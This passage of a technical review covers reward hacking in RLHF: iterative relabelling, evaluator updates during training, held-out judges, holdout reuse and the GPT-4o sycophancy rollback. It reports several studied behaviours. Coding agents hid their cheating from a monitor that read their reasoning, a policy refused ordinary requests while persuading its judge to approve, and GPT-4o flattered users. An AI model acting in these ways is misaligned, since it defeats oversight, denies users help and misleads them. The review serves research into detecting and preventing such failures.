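Wolf and colleagues tried the mean and the minimum of the ensemble's scores, but not a penalty on their spread. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the mean was no better than the latest reward model alone, and averaging the models' weights gave similar results. With 160 million parameters, all methods improved, the mean and the minimum most of all. By the fourth round, both performed nearly as well as pooling the data. But an ensemble takes more compute during policy training because every member has to score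 every response, so pooling is still the simpler choice.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

Bai and colleagues trained each new policy from the same starting model. Continuing from the previous policy would save work, but it would also carry over whatever that policy had learned to exploit. Wolf and colleagues compared both options with a third, in which each round starts from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights.

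Restarting the policy each round was the most robust approach. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. The same method of sampling preference data produced better policies in every round when combined with restarts, so the starting point caused the failure.

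They attribute the lack of recovery to falling entropy, meaning that the policy had narrowed to a small range of responses. This makes further learning difficult because training can't reinforce good responses that the policy no longer produces, and if both responses in a pair show the same exploit, the label does little to discourage it.

The mixture improved steadily from round to round but didn't perform as well as restarting, and it didn't recover the most overoptimised runs. It did better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match restarting after more rounds. The drawback of restarting is that every policy has to relearn the improvements of the previous rounds within the same number of steps.

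Correcting the estimator behind an uncertainty penalty may therefore come too late to fix a policy that has already exploited it. The corrected estimator is useful mainly for training a new policy.

### Why the rounds may not settle

Ideally, the process would end with a stable reward model, one that stays the same when engineers train a policy on it, label that policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees convergence to a single stable model under three conditions. The reward model's loss must be smooth and strongly convex in its parameters, two conditions that neural networks generally don't meet. The third is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the distribution of the policy's responses.

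Policy optimisation breaks the third condition. RPO relies on a formula for the optimal policy in which changing the gap between two responses' scores by δ multiplies their relative odds by exp(δ/β), where β is the KL coefficient. At β = 0.0001, a change of 0.001 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. PPO stops long before that optimum, but a small correction to the reward model can still move the next policy towards kinds of responses that nobody has labelled. A larger β would make the rounds more stable.

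A stable reward model would be accurate on the responses of the policy trained on it, but it could still underrate good responses that the policy never writes.

### Larger models and real annotators

In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, exploitation shrank from round to round but persisted. The same gold model labelled the data and measured the result, which made the setup favourable by hiding any bias in the labels, as in Zhai and colleagues' experiment. But it was also a harsh test, because small reward models trained on a few thousand comparisons are easy to exploit. The results can't establish how many rounds a large model needs, or whether the gains level off at the same point.

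Relabelling can also fail when the labeller is exploitable, because fresh labels then only teach the policy to exploit it. Oh and colleagues trained some policies on labels from DeBERTa, a weak reward model. Although the labels were always for the current policy's responses, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons judged by DeBERTa while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

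Human annotators are harder to fool, but they aren't reliable either. In Bai and colleagues' project, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Random disagreement averages out as labels accumulate, but if annotators share a bias, every round adds more labels that support it.

Retraining was also insufficient with a much larger policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on clinical counselling and creative writing. They identified behaviours that the reward model wrongly favoured, retrained the reward model on those behaviours and optimised a policy again, but the policy still exploited the reward model. They retrained the reward model only once, on known exploits, but version 12 of Meta's chat model shows that exploitation can also return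 after many rounds with real annotators.

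## Updating the evaluator while the policy trains

When engineers relabel in rounds, each policy trains against a fixed reward model. They can also update the evaluator during the run, every few steps or even at every step. (The evaluator is whatever produces the policy's reward, including any penalties.)

Suppose an exploit starts in 0.1% of responses and training doubles its odds every 10 steps. After 100 steps, about half of the responses contain it. If the evaluator changes every 5 steps, the odds grow by only 41% between updates. But an update can only correct errors that appear in the policy's samples, so the exploit still has to become common enough for a person or program to notice it.

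Frequent updates can also make training unstable, because behaviour that earned a high reward at one step may earn a low one soon afterwards. And since the evaluator learns from the policy's current output, its errors may shift along with the policy instead of disappearing, a problem called evaluator drift.

### Frozen and updated rewards in Atari games

Updating the evaluator during training is an older practice than training in rounds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies on simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. While each policy trained, people compared clips of its latest behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the researchers kept refitting a reward predictor to those comparisons.

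Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using a program that knew the true score instead of human judges. The resulting policies performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The team explains that the policy's behaviour changes during training, so a predictor fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward.

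To handle the changing reward, they chose policy-gradient algorithms, which cope well with such changes, and encouraged more exploration in the robot tasks. In the Atari games, they trained the predictor on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels carried enough weight. However, an old exploit could return once the labels that corrected it have dropped out.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a stricter test on nine games. In each of 500 rounds, they kept the reward model fixed for 100,000 steps of play, then trained it again with any new labels. Afterwards, they froze the final reward model from the best run, which had learned from all 6,800 labels, and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

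The new policy did not do significantly better in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

The finished reward model was therefore not robust on its own. It had been accurate enough for the policy it trained with, but a new policy took a different path and found errors that nobody had labelled. The protection came from continued updates, so developers can't assume that the final reward model from one successful run will work in another.

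When Ibarz and colleagues updated the reward model during training, they saw only temporary drops in the true score, mostly when labels were noisy. They also recalculated the reward of every stored experience with the current reward model before the policy learned from it, which kept outdated rewards out of training.

A program supplied the labels in most of these runs. When people supplied them, new labels arrived about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps of play, and results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the policy became passive. More frequent updates would not have helped, because the annotators would have applied the same preferences to the new labels.

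### CORE: refitting on a video generator's samples

Updates have to be much faster when the policy can follow the reward model's gradient directly. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step, working on a compressed version of the video called a latent. The reward model scores latents without turning them into pixels, and its gradient passes straight into the generator.

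With a frozen reward model and nothing else to restrain the generator, the videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Adding a loss that kept the generator fitting videos from a dataset slowed the decline, but over 1,000 steps the average reward still rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while the share of test videos with clear motion fell from 68% to 28%. At step 500, the reward model scored generated videos 0.753 on average and dataset videos only 0.554.

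CORE instead alternates between two kinds of update:

1. The reward model's final layers take ten training steps. Each step uses a new sample from the generator and two dataset videos for the same prompt, one preferred and one less preferred. A Bradley–Terry loss teaches the reward model to score the preferred video above both of the others.
2. The generator takes one step. Its loss penalises it for scoring below the preferred video but gives it no benefit for scoring higher. Further terms keep its features close to that video's and keep it fitting the dataset.

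CORE gets new supervision as fast as the generator changes, but nobody judges the new samples. It treats each one as worse than the preferred dataset video, so it pushes down a generated video's score even when that video is better than its dataset counterpart. All the information about quality comes from preferences recorded before training.

The table compares CORE with a variant. Both refit the reward model on current samples, but the variant trains the generator towards a fixed score of 0.9 and omits the term that keeps features close. The average covers six measures of video quality.

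| Run | Generator updates | Videos with motion | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 0 | 68.1% | 81.4 |
| Fixed target | 100 | 89.7% | 83.6 |
| Fixed target | 200 | 77.8% | 82.7 |
| Fixed target | 550 | 19.4% | 73.4 |
| CORE | at most 300 | 86.7% | 84.1 |

Updating the reward model was not enough, because the version with a fixed target improved at first and then produced almost motionless videos, which score well on consistency from frame to frame. Generated and dataset videos both scored around 0.55, so the generator never reached the fixed target of 0.9 and the loss kept pushing it towards higher scores. On 44% of generator steps under CORE's relative target, a higher score brought no further gain. After 100 further updates from the same starting point, 69.4% of videos had motion under the relative target and 56.9% under the fixed one, a difference of nine videos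 out of 72.

CORE's result is less secure than the table suggests. The appendix lists two runs with CORE's full objective, and their six scores average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the starting generator. Training also stopped at a point where the fixed-target version had not yet collapsed, so a longer run is needed to tell whether CORE prevents exploitation or only delays it.

The generator can still earn a high reward by imitating the dataset. Su and colleagues found that it copied camera and object movements from the paired videos, while subjects became less consistent between frames. The reward model also shares its early layers with the generator, so every generator update changes the features the reward model receives. The generator could in principle raise its score by shifting those features instead of improving the video. Fitting the dataset slows these changes in the features but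 doesn't stop them.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues, whose retrained reward model was still exploitable, keep the reward model fixed in their main method, Dynalize, and update a list of penalties instead. The reward is

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of listed behaviours in y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score. The list changes as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model examines 32 of the latest 512 responses, two for each of 16 prompts, together with their scores. It looks for flaws in responses that scored above average for their prompt.
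2. If a flaw appears for at least two prompts, the language model can propose a penalty. A second check rejects duplicates, and at most one new penalty joins the list each time.
3. A smaller language model checks every response against the list.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

This happens in the background without pausing training. Other models provide all the new supervision. Human preferences enter only through the fixed reward model, which learned from clinical psychologists in the counselling task and from readers' choices between stories in the writing task.

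Common exploits are penalised sooner than rare ones. If a flaw occurs at random in 1% of responses, it appears for two or more of the 16 prompts in only about 4% of checks. This rises to 47% of checks if the flaw occurs in 5% of responses, and to 84% if it occurs in 10%. Rare exploits can therefore persist for a long time, even if the language model recognises every example it sees.

One exploit was to begin counselling replies with "Okay". Under ordinary training, the share of such replies grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way until step 47, when a penalty on conversational filler, with "Okay, so" as an example, was added to the list.

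Baldo and colleagues trained for 200 steps and used a language model to grade the results, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize reached a higher peak and lost much less afterwards, but its final scores were still below that peak. Part of the gap exists because the peak is the highest of several noisy measurements. Even so, the results are more consistent with the method delaying the problem for a long time than removing it.

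The list also suggests that exploitation continued. Six of the 20 counselling penalties were added after step 150. A penalty on overlong stories was removed and had to be restored at step 45. Penalties on unrequested lectures about psychology were added at steps 25, 102 and 177 under slightly different descriptions. Either the policy had found variants that the existing penalties missed, or the check for duplicates had failed. By the end, replies still showed almost two of the 20 penalised behaviours on average, compared with more than four under ordinary training.

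A policy can also gain reward from a listed behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5. Patterns across responses are even harder to penalise, because the smaller model checks each response separately. Under ordinary training, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", which is harmless in any one story. No penalty will cover a false claim or bad advice that neither language model recognises.

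In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a language model redesign more of the evaluator. Every five training steps, the model revises the criteria, the way each criterion produces a score and the formula that combines the scores. They point out that a fixed scorer can fail even if the policy doesn't exploit it, because later responses all receive similar scores and the policy has little left to learn from. Before adopting a change, EvoRS applies the old and new evaluators to the same recent responses and keeps the old one unless a new one clearly helps. This should prevent some harmful updates, but a test on recent responses could miss a change that lets the policy gain reward from an older exploit again.

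### Hidden exploitation and outside anchors

The main objection to all these methods is the risk of shared blind spots. Wang and colleagues warn of a "newly obfuscated equilibrium", in which exploitation continues but is harder to see. Their clearest example is an experiment by Baker and colleagues with coding agents, in which a second model detected cheating by reading the agents' written reasoning. When the monitor's judgements became part of the training reward, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning and went on cheating.

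Something similar could happen with Dynalize. The policy may find it easiest to avoid penalties by switching to a variant of the same behaviour that the language models don't detect. It would then trigger few penalties, just as it would if it had stopped exploiting the reward model. CORE has the same ambiguity. Su and colleagues treat the nearly equal scores of generated and dataset videos as a good sign, but they also report that the reward model can barely distinguish the two, so the scores are weak evidence of equal quality.

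The usual reply is that outside information can anchor the evaluator. Wang and colleagues cite URPO, which trains one model as both policy and evaluator. In that work, rewards generated by the model alone often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, and human preference data remained necessary. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a riskier method that updates the reward model at every step on the policy's own samples. Its anchor is a second output trained to predict the average reward of each group of samples. If the reward model starts to overrate a whole group, that average rises too, so the second output can learn the same error.

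Outside anchors differ in how much they can correct. In the Atari experiments, the new labels covered the policy's latest behaviour, so they could correct an exploit nobody had foreseen. CORE's fixed preferences limit how far the reward model can drift, but they include no judgements of new kinds of video. The version with a fixed target presumably used the same preferences to train its reward model, and its videos still lost their motion.

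An anchor also passes its faults on to the evaluator. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues automatically labelled clips from human demonstrations as better than the policy's early clips. This helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where good play is hard to discover. In Breakout it lowered the score, because the demonstrators had not used the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall of bricks.

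The reply therefore only partly succeeds. People can't label samples every few steps at the scale of language-model training. Fixed data and model judges are fast enough, but they don't cover every exploit.

### What happens to the uncertainty estimate

None of these methods updates an uncertainty penalty during training. Christiano and colleagues came closest. They kept refitting an ensemble of three reward predictors, using the average prediction as the reward and the disagreement between predictors to choose clips for labelling. Choosing clips this way made results worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because choosing clips by its uncertainty estimates worked no better than choosing at random, and it slowed the reward model's updates. CORE, Dynalize and EvoRS have no uncertainty estimate.

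If engineers add an uncertainty penalty to a reward model that keeps changing, they have to update the uncertainty estimate too, because an old estimate describes where the previous reward model was unreliable. The table shows what can go wrong, using invented numbers, the ordinary answer A from the first example and λ = 1.5.

| Response | True value | New score | Old uncertainty | New uncertainty | Penalised, old | Penalised, new |
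|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| E, good and recently labelled | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 1.85 |
| F, bad and overrated since the update | −0.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.30 | 0.35 |

With the old uncertainty estimate, the policy learns to write F and avoid E. The new labels for E have made its score reliable, but E is still penalised as unfamiliar. F is penalised too little, because the update introduced an error in its score where the previous ensemble was confident. With the new estimate, E ranks first and F last.

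Even a refitted ensemble misses errors that all its members learn from the same labels. An estimate based on embeddings, such as AdvPO's, also becomes outdated whenever the network that produces the embeddings changes, because its matrix M summarises past embeddings. In a design like CORE's, where the policy and the reward model share layers, that would happen at every policy update, and engineers would have to keep recomputing the embeddings of all the preference data.

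## Checking progress with a held-out evaluator

Most of the defences so far change the policy's reward, whereas a held-out evaluator is a separate judge of quality whose scores never enter it. The evaluator can be a larger reward model, a language model from another developer, a program that checks answers or a group of people. Training doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting the evaluator's errors, so its scores can show when a rising proxy reward no longer means better responses. Engineers use them to decide when to stop training, which penalty weights to use and whether to release the trained policy.

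*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a typical routine. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers test prompts unlike those in training, and two judges grade the answers. One judge supplies the training reward, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. The gap between their scores estimates how much the training judge overrates the policy.

The gap can be large. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), language-model judges supplied the reward and 200 held-out problems with known answers served as the check. One judge's acceptance of the policy's answers to those problems rose from 57% to 91%. But when the policy always chose the most likely next word, no combination of policy and judge produced a detectable gain in accuracy, and with two of the weaker judges the smallest policy's accuracy fell to 9% and 2%. (Randomly sampled answers did become more accurate in two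 combinations, by 13 and 23 points, because the policy came to sample its most likely answers more often.)

Researchers usually choose penalty weights with the same kind of check. For each method, Coste and colleagues used the KL penalty that produced the highest final gold reward, and the RAMBO paper similarly tuned its weight by true returns. Outside an experiment there is no gold reward, so the quality of a weight is limited by the evaluator used to choose it.

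### Gold models in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the use of a gold reward model in place of people. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

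They found that simple formulas fit the gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence,

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

where α measures the early benefit of optimisation and β how quickly it wears off. They chose the first formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. It puts the best stopping point at d = α/(2β), so halving β quadruples the KL divergence that a policy can usefully reach. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

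If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy reward but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall in gold reward mainly to errors that appear as responses become less like the reward model's training data.

In their experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on other settings.

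Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of gold rewards and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Formulas of this shape fit their experiments closely. They imply that ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Engineers could use this to choose a rough stopping point before training, but the experiments covered best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the starting policy. PPO needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement, as Gao and colleagues found, so the budget would need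 recalibrating.

A gold model can't show how well its own scores match human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup captures the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not between the labels and what people want. A labeller may prefer a response that only appears to do what they asked. In an experiment with human labels, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. As in Zhai and colleagues' experiment, a gold model would not reveal such a failure. Gao and colleagues also doubted that their models were capable enough to actively manipulate an evaluator, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that are.

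### The winner's inflated score

Every score from a held-out evaluator has some sampling error because it comes from a limited number of prompts. If engineers score many checkpoints and keep the best, they are doing best-of-n selection with the held-out evaluator as the reward, and they tend to pick a checkpoint whose error was favourable.

The table shows how far the winning checkpoint's score exceeds its true value on average, assuming that all the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed. The last two columns also assume a true success rate of 50%.

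| Checkpoints compared | Inflation in standard errors | With 200 prompts | With 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 25 | 2.0 | 6.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8.9 points | 2.8 points |

With 200 prompts and ten equally good checkpoints, a team would therefore see a false improvement of about five points on average. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because checkpoints from one run answer the same prompts and make many of the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is half as large.

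*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports that the largest average gain in accuracy was 3.7 points when the most likely word was chosen at each step. It does not count this as evidence of real improvement, because the gain is about one standard error and each maximum was the highest of 20 to 25 checks.

Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint is still reasonable, since it is at least as likely as any other to be the best. But the score used to select it is biased upward. Testing the checkpoint again on fresh prompts gives an unbiased score.

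The problem is harder when each result influences what the team tries next. An engineer sees that λ = 2 beat λ = 1, tries λ = 3, changes the learning rate and checks again. After enough rounds, the settings fit the quirks of the test prompts, even though the policy never trained on those prompts.

### The reusable holdout

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used random data to show that selecting attributes with a holdout set can inflate the accuracy later measured on it. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them equally into training and holdout sets. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, built a classifier from them, and tested it on the holdout. With 500 attributes, the classifier appeared to be 63% accurate, but its true accuracy was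 50% because the labels were random.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can ask for the average of any score between 0 and 1, and the program responds as follows:

1. It calculates the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The threshold in the experiment was 0.04.
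3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers almost independent of any single holdout example, a property called differential privacy. The analyst therefore learns about the population the examples came from, but very little about the examples themselves. With Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted to the holdout set.

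An evaluation team would need two sets of prompts from the same source, an open one that developers can study and a closed one that only the program can read. The team would also need to set the threshold and the budget in advance and show developers the open-set score whenever the scores on the two sets agree within the threshold. Once the budget is used up, the team would have to replace the closed set, which few teams would find easy near a release date.

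The formal guarantee also requires a very large closed set at this scale. The longer paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives the proof. Suppose a team wants 100 checks, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence that every answer is within five points of the truth. With the theorem's constants, that takes about 55 million closed prompts. By a standard bound, using a fresh set for every check would take about 166,000 in total. The experiment worked with only 10,000 holdout examples, so the theorem is probably far too cautious, but a team using a small closed set would be relying on the experiment, not the proof.

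A second, more practical result in the longer paper is that developers can learn little about the closed set if they only ever get short answers from it. A hundred yes-or-no answers can form at most 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, and about 14,600 prompts are enough to keep the closed-set score within five points of its true value for every checkpoint that any of those sequences could lead to. A team that needs to reuse its prompts should therefore tell developers whether a checkpoint passed, but not its exact score.

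These guarantees assume that the prompts are independent draws from the population that matters. They apply to the average score the judge would give across that population, which may differ from the quality of the responses.

### Errors that fresh prompts don't remove

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias B(y) that depends on the response y, and random noise. Using more prompts averages out the noise, and a reusable holdout stops developers from fitting to the noise, but neither affects the bias.

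*Rubric Dropout* points out that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide a growing gap between them, because it only shifts one curve up or down. But the bias B(y) changes as the policy's responses change. Suppose a policy becomes more flattering during training and the true quality of its responses falls by 0.5. If the evaluator's bias towards flattery adds 0.3 to its scores over the same period, the scores will still fall by 0.2. If the bias adds 0.8, the scores will rise by 0.3, and using more prompts won't correct the error.

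The risk is greatest when the evaluator shares training data or tendencies with the reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case. Scores from its gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, were used to train smaller judges, which then supplied the reward for policies. The policies overoptimised when the smaller judges gave a score directly, but when those judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose along with the training reward.

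The responses themselves were bad. When Liu and colleagues read 100 of them from one policy, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that persuaded the judge to approve of the refusal. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this trick didn't help. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, a higher score than Gemini 2.5 received. (Policies trained from two other base models did not do as well on that benchmark.)

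The gold judge missed the exploitation when the reasoning judges had first been trained to imitate its written reasoning, but detected it when Liu and colleagues left out this step. On ordinary responses, the two versions of the smaller reasoning judge had almost the same agreement scores with the gold judge, 85.9 and 85.1, so a static test would not have distinguished them. The gold judge was held out in the usual sense, since it never scored a response for the training reward, but the training judge had learned its way of reasoning and apparently its weaknesses too.

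A shorter run would have missed most of the problem, because the gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then sharply.

Combining evaluators from different developers offers some protection. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 together, only for evaluation, and counts a criterion as satisfied only if all three agree that it is. On medical and scientific questions, each model matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another. A trick can still earn credit under this rule, but only if it fools all three models.

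A held-out judge's errors can also distort estimates of how much error an ensemble's members share. Afrin and Shihab show that if the judge's errors are independent of the ensemble's and have variance τ², treating its judgments as the truth adds τ² to the estimated variance of each member's error and to every covariance between members' errors, just as an error shared by all the members would. They suggest using two held-out evaluators of different kinds, such as a program that checks answers and a language model. If one estimates the members' errors separately with each evaluator and takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates, the evaluators' own errors cancel out on average, provided those errors are independent.

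### Whether judges still agree with people

Developers often validate a judge by its overall correlation with reference scores, but this can overstate how well the judge compares responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the gain possible with perfect choices. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which cancel out when two checkpoints are compared on the same prompts.

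On matched pairs, asking the judge to compare two responses directly instead of scoring each separately raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%, mostly because separate scores often tied. The reference scores came with the dataset and may not have been human votes, so these results are better evidence of how to use a judge than of how well it agrees with people.

Several studies compare judges with people on trained policies' responses. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons from all stages of a training run. One agreed with GPT-5-nano on 75.5% of them and the other on 75.0%, while the two agreed with each other on 78%. But the run used a method designed to prevent exploitation, and pooling the stages could hide a decline in agreement late in training.

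*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) comes closer to testing a judge on exploited responses. Three researchers rated the harmfulness of 150 responses, nearly all to simulated users whom a policy could manipulate. Agreement was 0.786 between the judge and the raters and 0.807 among the raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. In some environments the judge rated responses as less harmful than people did, so the researchers trust it to track changes in harmfulness during training but not to measure absolute levels. They also chose responses with a wide range of judge scores, which tends to make agreement look higher than it would among similar responses.

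*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained policy with its starting model, using four model judges and a group of human annotators. The model judges' majority vote favoured the trained policy in 63.3% of comparisons and the starting model in 13.3%. The human majority vote favoured them in 50.7% and 8.7%. The annotators recorded more ties, but when ties are excluded, both groups preferred the trained policy about five times out of six. The human sample was small and the annotators weren't experts.

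So model judges can still agree closely with people after ordinary amounts of training, sometimes nearly as closely as people agree with one another. The refusals that Liu and colleagues found suggest that this result may not hold under harder optimisation. A better test would measure agreement separately at several stages of a long run, especially on the responses with the highest proxy reward, where exploitation is most likely.

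### The GPT-4o rollback

People can miss exploitation too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

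OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
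| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions. It went with the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor held-out evaluator for this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just been added to the reward. Even if the test users were new to the model, they presumably liked agreeable answers for the same reasons as the users whose ratings had trained it. More users would have made the result more precise without removing this bias. The offline evaluations didn't rely on user ratings, but they didn't measure sycophancy either,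 so only the experts noticed signs of the problem, and they hadn't identified it as sycophancy.

OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and introduce an optional early testing phase for users. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already promised to let more users test models and give feedback before deployment. Extra testers will help only if OpenAI asks them about more than whether they like the answers. The new sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this failure, but if developers keep adjusting models until the models pass, the tests will become less reliable, as any test would.

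### Detecting an error without correcting it

Suppose a held-out evaluator correctly gives response C from the first example a score of −0.5. As C becomes common, the evaluator's average score falls, and the engineers stop the run and release an earlier checkpoint, which limits the harm to users. But the reward model still gives C a score of 2.5, and the ensemble's uncertainty is still only 0.2. The next policy trained on the same penalised reward can find C again, and the engineers would then have to stop that run too.

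Tuning λ with the evaluator doesn't correct the estimate either. It finds the best compromise between suppressing bad responses like C and keeping good but unusual ones like D, which is still necessary because of the estimate's errors.

To correct C's score, engineers have to add the evaluator's judgements to the reward model's training data. This relabelling passes the evaluator's biases to the reward model along with its corrections. The evaluator is then no longer held out, even if it never scores another response during training.

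Choosing checkpoints also passes information from the evaluator into the released model, but far less of it. Picking one of 100 checkpoints conveys at most about 6.6 bits, whereas 1,000 labelled comparisons can convey up to 1,000 bits. An evaluator used only to select checkpoints should therefore stay useful for much longer than one that supplies labels.

A team that wants both correction and a reliable check needs more than one evaluator. It could use a model judge for frequent monitoring and new labels, and keep expert testers with fresh prompts for the release decision. The second evaluator has to make different mistakes from the first, which is hard to arrange with language models alone. In Kohli's test, nine of them amounted to only about two independent judges.
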